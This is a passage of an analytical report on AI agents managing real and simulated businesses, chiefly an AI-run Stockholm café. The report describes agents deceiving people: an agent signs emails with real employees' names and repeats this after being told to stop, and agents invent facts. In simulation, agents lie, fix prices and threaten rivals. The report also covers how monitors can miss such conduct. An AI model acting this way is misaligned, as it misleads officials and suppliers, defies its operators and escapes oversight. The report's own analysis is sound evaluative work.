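Mona could apply for an outdoor seating permit by itself because the police, who handle these permits, had an online service that did not require BankID. Mona attached a sketch of the seating that it had generated without seeing the street. The police sent the application back for revision and later granted the permit.

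Mona pretended to be an Andon Labs employee in emails to the city's alcohol licensing department, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under a different colleague's name. PYMNTS doesn't explain why. Mona may have lost the instruction or taken it to cover only the first colleague. In either case, an email system that allowed only Mona's own name in the signature would have been more reliable than telling it to stop.

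The AI Village agents had also taken human names to get more replies, but they made those names up, while Mona used the names of real people. The city could have held these people responsible for statements they never made.

### Hiring, and the labour inspection

Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the two baristas Mona hired, at first thought the job advertisement was a joke, partly because it was posted on 1 April, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Its first line said that an AI was doing the hiring, he told Nextgov/FCW for *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). About 30 people applied, including some with doctorates and some from technology companies. Mona sensibly passed over those candidates for Grzelczak, who had four years' experience of making coffee, and interviewed him by voice for half an hour. He knew from the start that an AI was hiring,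 whereas Luna told at least one applicant in San Francisco only towards the end of the interview.

Mona sent the baristas messages at all hours. After it missed a supplier's deadline, an emergency order arrived at 5 a.m. and a barista had to come in on his day off. Grzelczak told Nova News that his pay was good, but he also brought up his right to disconnect from work.

Lukas Petersson told Fortune in an interview published in June that Sweden's labour protection authorities had inspected the café and that it passed. The result has no bearing on the shop in San Francisco, where different laws apply. It is good evidence that an employer in Sweden can lawfully put an agent in charge of daily work, at least when a company holds the contracts and guarantees the pay, but weaker evidence that Mona was a good manager, because a workplace can meet the legal standard even if its manager sends messages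 at night.

The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is more critical but less reliable. A program wrote the text, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. The entry says no direct harm has occurred, but gives violations of labour rights as the reason for including the case.

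### Eggs, tomatoes and napkins

In its first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, four first-aid kits and nine litres of coconut milk. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the Hall of Shame.

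Mona also ordered too much bread on some days. On others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to buy replacements through an expensive grocery delivery service. It once placed ten orders with a supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

Hanna Petersson blamed Gemini's limited context window. Once an old order has dropped out of it, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". If that is the cause, Mona is likely to buy things it already has and to make fewer mistakes on tasks that don't depend on past orders.

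| Mistake | What Mona needed to know | Could a forgotten order explain it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves | How many the café had and would use | Yes, if they came in several orders |
| Ten orders in 48 hours | What it had just ordered, and that each delivery costs money | Partly |
| Bread ordered too late | The deadline, and whether today's order had gone out | Partly |
| Too much bread | How many sandwiches the café would sell | Only if it ordered twice |
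| 120 eggs | That the kitchen had no stove | No |
| Canned tomatoes | That canned tomatoes make a poor sandwich | No |

The napkins fit her explanation best. At 50 customers a day and two napkins each, 6,000 would last 60 days, which is a lot to store but not absurd. At ten customers a day, they would last 300 days. If Mona ordered 1,000 napkins six times, it probably forgot its earlier orders, but if it ordered all 6,000 at once, it either misjudged the café's needs or didn't notice the size of a wholesale carton. Andon Labs could check the supplier's invoices to find out how many orders there were.

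The eggs and tomatoes need a different explanation. Mona may never have known that the kitchen had no stove, or may have lost that information. But it proposed the oven after the baristas had reminded it, and still didn't foresee what would happen to an egg in one. With the tomatoes, Mona remembered the problem but chose a bad solution. Canned tomatoes do keep longer, but a model that has only read about tomatoes may treat canned and fresh ones as closer substitutes in a sandwich than they are.

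Mona's missed bread deadlines had more to do with timing than with old orders. It woke every half hour, so it had many chances to order before each deadline. A reminder an hour beforehand would probably have prevented most of the failures. Claudius had received a tool in 2025 for setting reminders.

The limit Hanna Petersson described could also be partly due to the scaffold's design, as it was in Andon Labs' first vending simulation, where full context windows did not explain the breakdowns either. An easy test for the café would be to include a running list of purchases in every input. If the duplicate orders stopped but purchases like the canned tomatoes continued, forgetting would explain the duplicates but not the other purchases.

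Mona also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without taking into account that the driver had no key or door code. This may be the delivery that made a barista lose his day off. In another case, Mona booked an event for 150 people and failed to tell the staff.

### Suppliers and police who had not agreed to take part

When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it. Simon Willison (2026) objected to these emails and to the seating sketch that a police officer had to reject. He thinks it is unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people" who never chose to take part, and argues that a person should approve any agent action that affects outsiders.

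The baristas had applied for a job with an AI manager, and customers can learn from a greeting in the café who runs it. The suppliers and officials had no choice about dealing with an AI, and the licensing department was also misled about who was writing. Willison compares the case with a 2025 incident in which the AI Village agents infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him an unsolicited thank-you email. He considers the café much worse, because a supplier has to deal with a mistaken order, whereas Pike could delete the email.

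Andon Labs' general defence of the café is that it is a way to find out how agents fail before other people run them without oversight. The company describes it as a controlled environment, not a commercial venture. This is a serious reason for the trial, because suppliers will lose much more time if thousands of businesses use agents that behave like Mona. Another possible defence is that suppliers get paid and that human customers also send panicky emails.

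But this defence doesn't require the emails to go out. If a member of staff had read the application first, Andon Labs would still have learned that Mona draws streets it has never seen, and the police wouldn't have had to deal with it. The company would lose information about how outsiders respond, for instance whether a wholesaler stops dealing with a customer that keeps cancelling. It would also have to pay someone to read the messages, and the café would look less autonomous. These drawbacks seem modest for messages to public authorities. They are larger for routine orders, where waiting for approval could make Mona miss a deadline.

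Operators have since restricted some contact with outsiders. By June 2026, agents in the AI Village needed staff approval to message anyone who had not written to them first. Faisal reports that the rules of Andon Labs' December trial of 15 online businesses forbade unsolicited sales messages. Neither rule would have stopped Mona's emergency emails, because they went to suppliers it already did business with.

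### Where the money went

The café took 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) in its first two weeks, which a PYMNTS headline calls a boom. The QR code and pastry deals made up 27% of that figure, if it includes them. Over about two months, sales came to roughly $9,000, while Mona paid suppliers about $15,000. If the two months began with the opening, sales fell from about $330 a day in the first two weeks (about $240 without the two deals) to a little over $90 a day afterwards.

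For every $1 that customers paid, Mona spent about $1.67 on supplies, not counting rent, wages and other fixed costs. If ingredients normally cost a third of the menu price, sales of $9,000 would use $3,000 of ingredients, and Mona spent five times that. Some of the other $12,000 presumably bought cups, cleaning goods and other things a new café needs that last for months. The eggs, napkins and gloves in the Hall of Shame are cheap, so they can't account for much of the rest. Bread and other fresh food wasted day after day, along with emergency deliveries, probably cost more.

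The money also ran down for reasons that had little to do with supplies. In May, an Associated Press report carried by PBS said the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Landymore blames needless purchases for the loss of more than three-quarters of the budget. But if the $13,000 deposit came out of the same account, it was by far the largest item, and it would not be a loss because a tenant normally gets a deposit back.

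When the reporter for Nextgov/FCW visited in June, a screen on the wall showed that the café's 300,000 kronor on 15 March had shrunk to 18,486, a loss of 93.8%. The loss was about $26,000 at the exchange rate used in the article. The $6,000 gap between supplier payments and sales accounts for less than a quarter of it. Most of the loss must have come from other costs, including some from the month before the café sold anything.

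The starting figures of $21,000 and 300,000 kronor don't match, because $21,000 is about 198,000 kronor at the exchange rate PYMNTS used. Andon Labs may have added money after the first report, or the figure on the screen may include something that the budget did not.

### From Gemini to GPT-5.5

By the June visit, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. Grzelczak believed the company wanted to compare how the two models managed a business.

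Under GPT-5.5, Mona gave away less and placed smaller orders, but it often let reordering stall and started little on its own. Grzelczak had found the earlier Mona flexible and undemanding, but the new one checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anybody had tried to sell them some. On the day of the visit, most of the menu was unavailable, including cinnamon buns, which Mona hadn't ordered.

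An agent can ask many questions without showing much initiative, because checking the stock is only useful if an order follows. Mona did consider costs. When Grzelczak asked for a refrigerator for sandwiches, it looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate. It then agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance, after he pointed out that they spoiled before they sold.

Smaller orders reduce waste, but they can easily cost more than they save. Suppose a bun costs the café 10 kronor and sells for 40. Each unsold bun loses the café 10 kronor, while each bun it runs short loses 30 kronor in profit. The café does best if it orders enough to meet demand on about three days out of four (30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 75%) and accepts some leftovers on most of those days, so an agent that never has leftovers is ordering too little. Shortages may also reduce future sales, which this calculation leaves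 out, because a customer who finds half the menu unavailable has less reason to return.

These differences may come from the models, but the café's circumstances also changed, so this case alone isn't enough to tell. GPT-5.5 inherited thousands of napkins and very little cash, so any manager would have ordered less. Gemini ran the café in its opening weeks, when journalists were writing about it. Mona also had obvious opportunities to take initiative early on, such as getting permits and hiring staff, but that work was finished by the time GPT-5.5 took over. By then the baristas had also learned which orders to question, and the season had changed.

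Chance also affects the results. In the December trial, each model ran five businesses at the same time. Five businesses on Andon Labs' results page made 11 sales in total, so they must be Claude Fable 5.2's, and they lost between $95 and $503 each. If one model's results vary fivefold between businesses, comparing one café under each of two models can't show whether the better result came from skill or luck. Andon Labs could have alternated the models every two weeks for several months, which would at least have spread the effects of season and novelty across both. It could also have given both models the same records and compared the orders they proposed, as it later did with Luna's staffing decisions.

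The December trial also shows that caution can easily be mistaken for skill. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent very little, even though it sold nothing. A café manager that buys less will lose money more slowly for a while too, but it still needs sales to cover the rent.

### Fewer than ten purchases a day

Tuutti (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

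Some causes of the low sales may be unrelated to the ordering. In April the signs on the street were so small that one visitor walked past the entrance twice, according to Business Today (2026). The visitor emailed Mona about it and got no answer at the time. A human manager would have seen the problem on arriving for work, but Mona depended on somebody telling it. The café had a logo over the door and an awning by June, so poor signs can't be the whole explanation for November.

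The bill for the model is high partly because Mona runs whether or not anyone comes in. If each half-hourly check takes ten turns of the agent loop and the model reads 30,000 tokens per turn, the 48 checks in a day would use 14.4 million tokens and cost about $43, at an assumed price of $3 per million. Nine customers who each spent 50 kronor would bring in about $48. On these illustrative figures, a quiet café could spend nearly all its takings on the model before paying for coffee, wages or rent. Waking Mona less often would cut the bill but leave staff and suppliers waiting longer for an answer.

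## Which failures recur and which have faded

Of the five business trials in this table, only the later phase of the office shop made money. The agents did better at single tasks with an end date.

| Case | Dates | Model | Task | Money | Physical work | Goal met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office shop, first phase | March–April 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Make a profit | About $1,000 fell to $770 | Andon Labs staff | No |
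| Office shop, second phase | To December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Make a profit | Small weekly profits from October | Andon Labs and Anthropic staff | Yes, from October |
| Newsroom machine | Three weeks in late 2025 | Claude | Make a profit | Started with $1,000, ended about $1,000 in debt | People on site | No |
| Story in the park | May–June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gather 100 people | None | A volunteer host | Partly, 23 came |
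| Park clean-ups | One week in February 2026 | Several Village models | Get a park cleaned | None | Volunteers | Partly |
| Village showcase | 8–13 June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 | Organise an event | A rented venue | The host and two friends | Yes, 15 came |
| Gym assembly | Early 2026 | Not named | Get a gym assembled | No spending limit | A hired handyman | Yes |
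| San Francisco shop | From April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably Opus 4.8 later | Make a profit | $100,000 to start | Two or three employees | No |
| Stockholm café | From April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 by June | Make a profit | About $21,000 to start | Two baristas | No |

The last column depends heavily on how the operators worded the goal. The 2026 goal was only to hold an event, so 15 guests were enough, while the 23 guests in Dolores Park fell far short of the goal of 100. Profit is a hard target for any business in its first months, and the Associated Press attributes much of the café's early spending to one-off set-up costs. But more time hasn't helped either business so far. Slashdot summed up a September visit to the San Francisco shop as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast", and the café still had no profit in November.

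### Work that begins and ends in text

The agents were consistently good at research, written negotiation, forms and advertising. They found obscure suppliers, agreed terms with artists, applied for permits and wrote job advertisements. Fortune reports that the café's agent also screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Andon Labs also relied on AI research when it chose where to open. The founders had wanted to sell food in San Francisco, but the models they consulted found no quick way to do it. Petersson said on Latent Space that the wait was four months in San Francisco, compared with two weeks in Stockholm.

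In most of this work, the agent deals with a competent person. A police officer sends a bad sketch back, and an applicant asks what the job involves, so a mistake often leads to nothing worse than another exchange of messages.

Agents also found workers and volunteers fairly easily. About 30 people applied to work at the café, and one tweet was enough to find a host for the reading in the park. Customers were much harder to find. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the December trial of online businesses, 10 of the 15 businesses had made no sales, according to Andon Labs' results page.

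### Losing track of records

Luna forgot the staff handbook it had written, Mona bought things the café already had, and Vendo lost track of its orders. A larger context window might prevent Mona's repeat orders but would do little to help Luna, because the handbook was in storage all along.

Nextgov/FCW reports that Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista at the café, beat the agent Mona at chess because it couldn't remember where the pieces were and gave up after a few moves. If the scaffold had sent the current position back to the model with every move, Mona could at least have finished the game.

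People designed the customer records and stock lists that Claudius used in the office shop. Andon Labs has also let models build their own tools for a business similar to a vending machine, with poor results. Backlund said on Latent Space that the models built complicated inventory systems with unnecessary parts and didn't improve them as they went along. Petersson's impression was that models write good tools for people but not for themselves. For now, the quality of an agent's records probably depends on how well its operators design them, though Backlund thinks this is very likely to change.

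Newer models are better at keeping going. The models in the first Vending-Bench often stopped working partway through a run. Backlund said that by spring 2026 newer models always survived the full simulated year. Luna and Mona have also run for months. They still lose records, but losing one no longer ends the business.

### Missing knowledge of a place or object

Mona ordered eggs for a kitchen with no stove and sent a driver to a locked door, and three of the Village's models misidentified a coat hanger. Sometimes nobody had given the agent the fact it needed, and other times the model misinterpreted text or a camera image that contained it.

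Models have been very poor at understanding rooms from pictures, though they have apparently begun to improve. In Andon Labs' Blueprint-Bench, a model gets 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and has to draw the floor plan, so it must work out which photographs show the same room from different angles. Petersson said in spring 2026 that no model had scored statistically better than chance. A second version of the test found "first signs" of spatial ability, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*, with Gemini 3 Flash ahead of Google's Gemini Robotics.

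An agent can partly make up for poor vision by asking questions. In Butter-Bench, another Andon Labs test, language models steer a small wheeled robot around a home. If someone asks the robot to collect a cup, it can't see whether the cup is on board yet, so the model has to ask on Slack before driving off. Mona could likewise have asked a barista whether the driver had a key. The models that guessed at the coat hanger all answered confidently, though they could easily have asked to see it from another side.

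A list of the kitchen's equipment might have prevented the egg order. But nobody can write down everything a person notices when they walk into a room, so lists will help only with the objects someone thought to include.

### Giving way to people

In 2025 Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and reporters talked it into emptying its machine. Anthropic and Andon Labs both blame the models' training as helpful assistants. Andon Labs wrote in its 2025 safety report that agents gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Staff or a friendly customer could effectively counter this by reminding the agent about profit. If a reminder was enough, the agent probably hadn't lost its goal but gave customers' messages more weight.

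This failure has faded in dealings with customers. Claudius now quotes more sensible prices, and Luna refused to bargain over a hoodie. Petersson thinks newer models behave less like assistants because developers use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. That is plausible, but the operators also changed the tools and instructions.

Agents show less sign of improvement in dealing with staff. Luna and Mona granted every request for time off during the period one report covers. An agent can check a price against the item's cost, but it may have only the employee's word when judging an excuse.

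Mona lost money on one event at the café in return for "strategic exposure", according to Distill Intelligence. New cafés make such deals, and whether this one was a concession or a sensible investment depends on how many customers it brought in.

### Fabrication

The agents' false statements have become more believable. In 2025 Claudius claimed to be wearing a blazer and o3 claimed to own a phone. In 2026 Luna invented a reason for closing at weekends, and Mona signed emails to the city with the names of two real employees, as PYMNTS reports.

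When a fact is missing, a model trained to answer questions can easily invent a plausible answer and may then stick to it. The 2025 safety report found that agents usually apologised and corrected themselves when somebody objected. But somebody has to recognise the error first, and a customer who knows that a language model can't wear a blazer has no way of knowing whether a shop really decided to close on Saturdays. The published examples therefore can't show that newer models fabricate less, because people are less likely to notice the newer fabrications.

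A subtler case occurred in the Village in June 2026. While one group of agents prepared the showcase, Claude Opus 4.5, in the other chat room, stopped adding to a numbered series of short texts from one afternoon to the next. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model, the agents decided the silence was intentional. They may have been joking, since their goal that week was to surprise one another. If they meant it, they had invented an explanation for what was more likely a stalled program, much as the agents of 2025 kept believing in a mailing list.

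Complete breakdowns have nearly disappeared. In 2025 a manager agent wrote in capital letters in its reasoning about a "nuclear" payment crisis because staff hadn't dealt with some refunds for half an hour. Andon Labs warned that this kind of language can escalate until an agent stops using its tools efficiently. In Butter-Bench, a robot running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 couldn't recharge because its charger wasn't working, and the model wrote a musical about the problem. Later models reacted far more mildly when Andon Labs tried to reproduce the breakdown. Some alarmist language remains, such as Mona's emails to suppliers with the subject "EMERGENCY".

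### Waiting until prompted

An unhappy customer's message starts the agent's next turn, but no message arrives when a bread order is missing. This is probably why Mona missed deadlines and why Luna let most of an employee's late arrivals pass without a formal record. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, likewise cites Luna's case as an example of agents struggling to act without direct prompts.

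A timer solves only part of the problem, because the model still has to notice what is missing. Mona woke every half hour but still missed the deadlines. In 2025 Andon Labs sent its vending agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. The message was meant to show staff the agents' reasoning, and it may have done that well, but such a broad question is unlikely to remind an agent of a particular order. For that purpose, a program that writes "no bread ordered for tomorrow" at two in the afternoon would be much more useful.

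The same weakness appears at live events, where delays of seconds matter. Two days before the showcase, the Village agents rehearsed one demonstration without a mistake in under two and a half minutes, but on the night Kimi K2.6 missed its cue. It later attributed this to condensing its memory at the time, and proposed never doing so during a live slot and checking the chat every 15 seconds. Another proposal was for an agent to step in whenever a colleague had been silent for about 30 seconds. Operators could try these procedural changes with the models they already have.

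This failure shows the least sign of fading of the six kinds. Reordering at the café stalled more often after GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini.

### Ignorance of law or custom

Claudius offered a security guard less than the minimum wage, Seymour Cash drafted an illegal onion contract, and Luna approved shifts on all seven days of the week. Models are trained on a great deal of legal text, but a request for cheap onions doesn't look like a legal question, so the model may never use that knowledge.

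Andon Labs opened in a second country partly to see how far models' knowledge of local rules extends. Petersson said on Latent Space that models know the American system well because so much of their training text is in English, and that he wondered whether they would know the details of Swedish permits. Mona handled the permits fairly well but was worse at following local customs. It messaged baristas outside working hours, which PC Gamer points out is especially unwelcome in Sweden. Manners between a boss and a barista are mostly unwritten, unlike permit rules, which are on official websites. An agent that runs day and night also has no schedule of its own that separates evening from morning.

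No before-and-after comparison exists for this kind of failure. The examples from 2026 look about as serious as those from 2025, but the 2026 agents had staff and premises, so many more rules applied to them.

### Three before-and-after pairs

The best evidence of change comes from three cases in which operators repeated a task or continued it with another model.

| Pair | Better the second time | Not better | What else changed |
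| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office shop, spring and late 2025 | Prices above cost, more reliable orders | Naive about unusual proposals | Tools, instructions, number of sites, customers tired of haggling |
| Village events, 2025 and 2026 | Agents caught their own mistakes beforehand | Slow or silent on the night, fewer guests | Venue and host from the first day, less time, no visitors in the chat |
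| Café under Gemini and under GPT-5.5 | Smaller orders, closer stock checks | Reordering stalled, much of the menu unavailable on one visit | Little cash left, shelves full of supplies, opening publicity over |

Each pair is weak evidence by itself because something besides the model also changed. But those other changes differed from case to case, and in all three the later agents checked more. Claudius looked up costs before quoting a price, Claude Fable 5 tested the event's materials by posing as a shy guest, and Mona counted stock down to the box. Customers growing tired of haggling can't explain Mona's stock counts, and a shortage of cash can't explain Fable 5's tests. The obvious change common to all three cases is the model, although at Anthropic the new instructions also required the checks.

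The later agents were not clearly better at acting at the right moment. They missed cues at the showcase and failed to order buns at the café. The office shop provides little evidence on this, since customers' messages started most of Claudius's work. That may be one reason the shop became profitable and the café didn't.

### What a checklist can fix

Many of the failures have a mechanical remedy that would work with a mediocre model. The remedy usually leaves a harder question behind.

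| Failure | Rule or record that would catch it | Question that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cubes sold below cost | A checkout that refuses the price | Will anyone pay more? |
| Late arrivals without a warning | A counter that alerts the manager | Is the excuse a good one? |
| Bread ordered too late | An alert before the deadline | How many sandwiches will sell? |
| The same supplies bought twice | A list of recent orders in every input | Does the café need them at all? |
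| Messages to staff at night | A tool that holds them until the next shift | Is this an emergency? |
| Forged papers from the board | A fixed list of who can change the rules | Should the rules change anyway? |

The checks in the middle column work because software can settle each matter from facts already on record. The questions in the right column depend on what people want or will do, and they determine most of a business's profit or loss. Better checks stopped Claudius from selling at a loss in an office where demand already existed, but they would have done little for the ten online businesses that made no sales.

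People also tend to write rules after something has gone wrong. Each rule covers the failure that prompted it, and the next customer may try something else. Anthropic's agents had price checks when the onion contract came up, but these didn't help because the problem with the contract wasn't its price.

### Ruthless pursuit of profit

In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs described little sign of ruthlessness among its agents. They tried to expand their businesses, as expected, but never refused maintenance or a shutdown. In months of working together, no agent had tried to get around a decision by the manager agent.

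That changed in simulation with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Andon Labs had another model search the records of its runs. Petersson recalled on Latent Space that it found ten lies, many price agreements with rivals, and one case in which Opus 4.6 exploited another agent's desperate situation. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, made a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then threatened to stop supplying it. Petersson said that the behaviour had continued in every Anthropic model since Opus 4.6, but that OpenAI's and Google's models almost never did such things.

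In later results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, but the stronger GPT-6 Astra did not. These results don't support a simple division between developers or the idea that more capable models are more ruthless.

Models' conduct depends heavily on their instructions. When Andon Labs told models that it would score them only on how ethical they were, the misconduct stopped. Instructions between that and a demand for profit at any cost produced intermediate amounts of misconduct. Models behaved worse when told that they were in a simulation and that their actions affected nobody. Petersson compares this to killing a character in a video game, which worries nobody because people can tell a game from real life. He isn't sure that models can, and he doubts that aggressive instructions justify misconduct. Operators of real businesses will be tempted to write such instructions.

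The published record of the real shops contains nothing as calculated as the price agreements. The nearest thing is Mona's use of colleagues' names to get a faster answer from officials. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models Petersson listed as aggressive in simulation, but it was lenient with its staff. The difference could come from the instructions, or from the employees' ability to write back and explain themselves. An agent might therefore treat a supplier it knows only by email more harshly than the people it talks to every day.

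In one simulated run, Opus 4.6 considered whether a $3.50 refund was worth paying when every dollar mattered, told the customer that the refund was coming, and never sent it. The promise pleased the customer and cost the shop nothing. A program that compared promised refunds with payments would catch this, but it would miss a false claim to a supplier about a rival's price, which would leave no mismatch in the shop's accounts.

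## How much people helped, and what such trials can prove

People helped the agents in every one of these trials, so they deserve part of the credit for a profitable week or a finished gym. Some of the help was what any shop manager gets from an employer and staff. In other cases, a person made the decision that the trial was supposed to test.

### Help that any manager would need

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a competent person in the agent's place would have needed the same help.

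| Help | Example | Would a competent person have needed it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lease and bank account | The founders signed for the San Francisco shop | Yes, the company that owns a shop usually signs |
| Employment contracts | Andon Labs employs the staff of the shop and the café | Yes, for the same reason |
| Starting money | $100,000 for Luna | Yes |
| Electronic ID | Somebody with a BankID had to log in for Mona | No, most managers in Sweden have their own |
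| Physical work | Baristas made the coffee | Partly, since the manager of a tiny café often serves too |
| Approval of purchases | A person reviewed everything Claudius bought in 2025 | For large sums, but hardly for cola |
| Facts about the place | Baristas explained what the oven would do to eggs | Seldom, after one look at the kitchen |
| Correction of a belief or plan | Visitors told the Village agents that their mailing list did not exist | Seldom |

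Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) describes the agent as in charge of nearly every aspect of the café except physically making and serving the coffee. That is roughly accurate for the daily decisions. Andon Labs provided the lease and the contracts, but an employer would have provided them to a human manager too, so this help counts very little against Mona.

Andon Labs's backing made it easier for the agent Luna to recruit. Somebody who accepts a job from Luna gets a contract and guaranteed pay from a company, so they are really trusting Andon Labs. An agent with no company behind it would have a much harder time finding staff, and probably a landlord.

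Luna has given two different answers about who is responsible. In its post for Andon Market, it wrote that it owned the outcomes, including any failure of the store. It told Sherwood News that Andon Labs owned the outcome. The second answer is legally correct, since the founders signed the lease and will still owe the rent if Luna fails.

### Help that replaced the agent's judgement

The hours people spend are a poor measure of how much they help. Binksmith ended the Village agents' search of about two weeks with one message suggesting a park. A year later, Schiavo spent days on errands for the second event, but much of that work carried out plans the agents had made. People probably had more influence on the decisions behind the first event, even though they put more labour into preparing the second.

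Approving purchases can be either kind of help, depending on how often the reviewer refuses. Suppose a shop makes $100 a week in profit and a reviewer blocks one foolish order that would have lost $500. That refusal saves five weeks' profit, which will appear in the accounts as the agent's. People were still reviewing Claudius's purchases during the profitable autumn of 2025, so the missing count of refusals makes it hard to judge how much of the profit was due to the agent.

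Some of the corrections people make to agents' plans are never recorded. When the Village agents planned a second gathering with cake, Schiavo joked that they might ask her for 74 plastic forks, whale milk and no napkins. In that case, she wrote, she might have to leave out the whale milk and bring napkins anyway. The guests would have seen a well-supplied party, but the agents' logs would have contained only the original order. Baristas and shop assistants presumably make such corrections all the time.

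### What one or two shops can show

Petersson said on Latent Space that one café and one store are too few to support statistically significant conclusions about which models make a profit in the real world. He thinks the trials can still show whether a model behaves in ways that people should trust.

Ranking models by profit would take far more shops than Andon Labs has. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models requires about 16 × (spread ÷ difference)² shops per model, where the spread is the standard deviation of profit between similar shops. If the spread is $5,000 a month and one model really earns $2,500 a month more than the other, each model needs 16 × 2² = 64 shops. Andon Labs has one shop and one café, which sell different things in different countries.

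A single case can prove that something is possible, but it gives almost no information about how often it happens. Luna invented a reason for closing at weekends, which shows that agents of that kind can do this. Bengt got one gym assembled at the first attempt, but an agent that succeeds at only one such job in 20 would still have a 5% chance of doing that.

No human manager has run any of these businesses under the same conditions, so a loss is hard to interpret. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson advises large companies to make a similar comparison by building a "shadow copy" of themselves, letting an AI run it in parallel and seeing where it fails.

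Novelty affected nearly everyone who dealt with the agents. It drew volunteers, shop customers who wanted to see an AI, and customers of the newsroom's machine who wanted to break one. Schiavo suspected that her guests at the reading had come out of curiosity, as she had, though she also hoped to set a precedent for people cooperating with AI. She expected many others to ignore the agents' request as spam. Novelty therefore makes the agents look better at recruiting than they would be if such requests were common, and it could raise or lower their profit.

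### Which stories get published

An agent that runs for months produces far more text than anyone can read. Backlund said on Latent Space that the staff skim the messages, occasionally have models look through them, and are probably missing some things. Petersson said that for the simulated runs, they asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whether anything interesting had happened that they could tweet about. This can help them find unusual events such as a price cartel, but it doesn't reliably show how often a model orders the right amount of stock. He also said the company would choose its next kind of business by what tells the story best.

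This biases the record both against the agents and in their favor. An agent ordering eggs for a kitchen without a stove makes a better story than a week of correct orders, so readers probably hear too much about blunders. They also hear too little about the small ways people helped, such as by bringing napkins.

The operators have opinions about AI as well as products to sell. Petersson writes in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that he thinks artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is likely enough within five years that he acts as if it will happen. He admits that he may believe this because he wants to be someone who does. He also said on Latent Space that calls to pause AI development sound ridiculous to people who think of models as chatbots, but more reasonable to people who have seen what models can do. He therefore has reasons to publish both impressive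 and alarming results. Neither reason applies to dull results, which are the most useful for estimating reliability.

### What researchers recommend

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defends this type of trial, which it calls an open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and judge it mainly by reading a record of what it did. The paper counts both Project Vend and the AI Village as examples. Its main argument is that a task precise enough for a computer to grade is also precise enough for developers to train on, so high benchmark scores can overstate how well a model will do elsewhere. Scores can also understate a model's ability, for instance when a website's CAPTCHA stops an agent that could have done the rest of the task.

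For that reason the researchers want people to help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. The Village agents failed to order a pizza in Dolores Park because they had no payment card, so the failure is not evidence about their judgement. Schiavo suggested giving Claude a prepaid card to see what would happen, which by this standard would have been a better test.

In the group's own first trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to publish a simple breathing-exercise app in Apple's App Store. It built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval requirement or a software crash. The other was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details it already had. The agent also made up a phone number when Apple's form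 asked for one, which was visible in the logs but not from the successful outcome.

The trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that paid for building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Mona's regular checks at the Stockholm café also cost money whether or not a customer comes in.

The paper ends with six recommendations, and the trials in shops and parks follow them unevenly.

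| Recommendation | Where the trials follow it | Where they fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State what the trial measures | Vending-Bench 2 has one clear score | Luna had to make a profit, but the founders expected a loss |
| Record every intervention | Andon Labs disclosed its prompts before Luna's dismissal decision | The published accounts contain no complete list |
| Study and release the logs | Anyone could watch the AI Village online | Andon Labs and Anthropic have mostly published excerpts |
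| Monitor the agent as it works | Other models watched the vending agents for misconduct | They saw short stretches of text and often couldn't check a claim |
| Do a dry run | A simulation preceded the office shop | The simulated customers couldn't haggle |
| Report the cost | The AI Village costs about $50,000 a year | Anthropic has not disclosed the cost of Project Vend |

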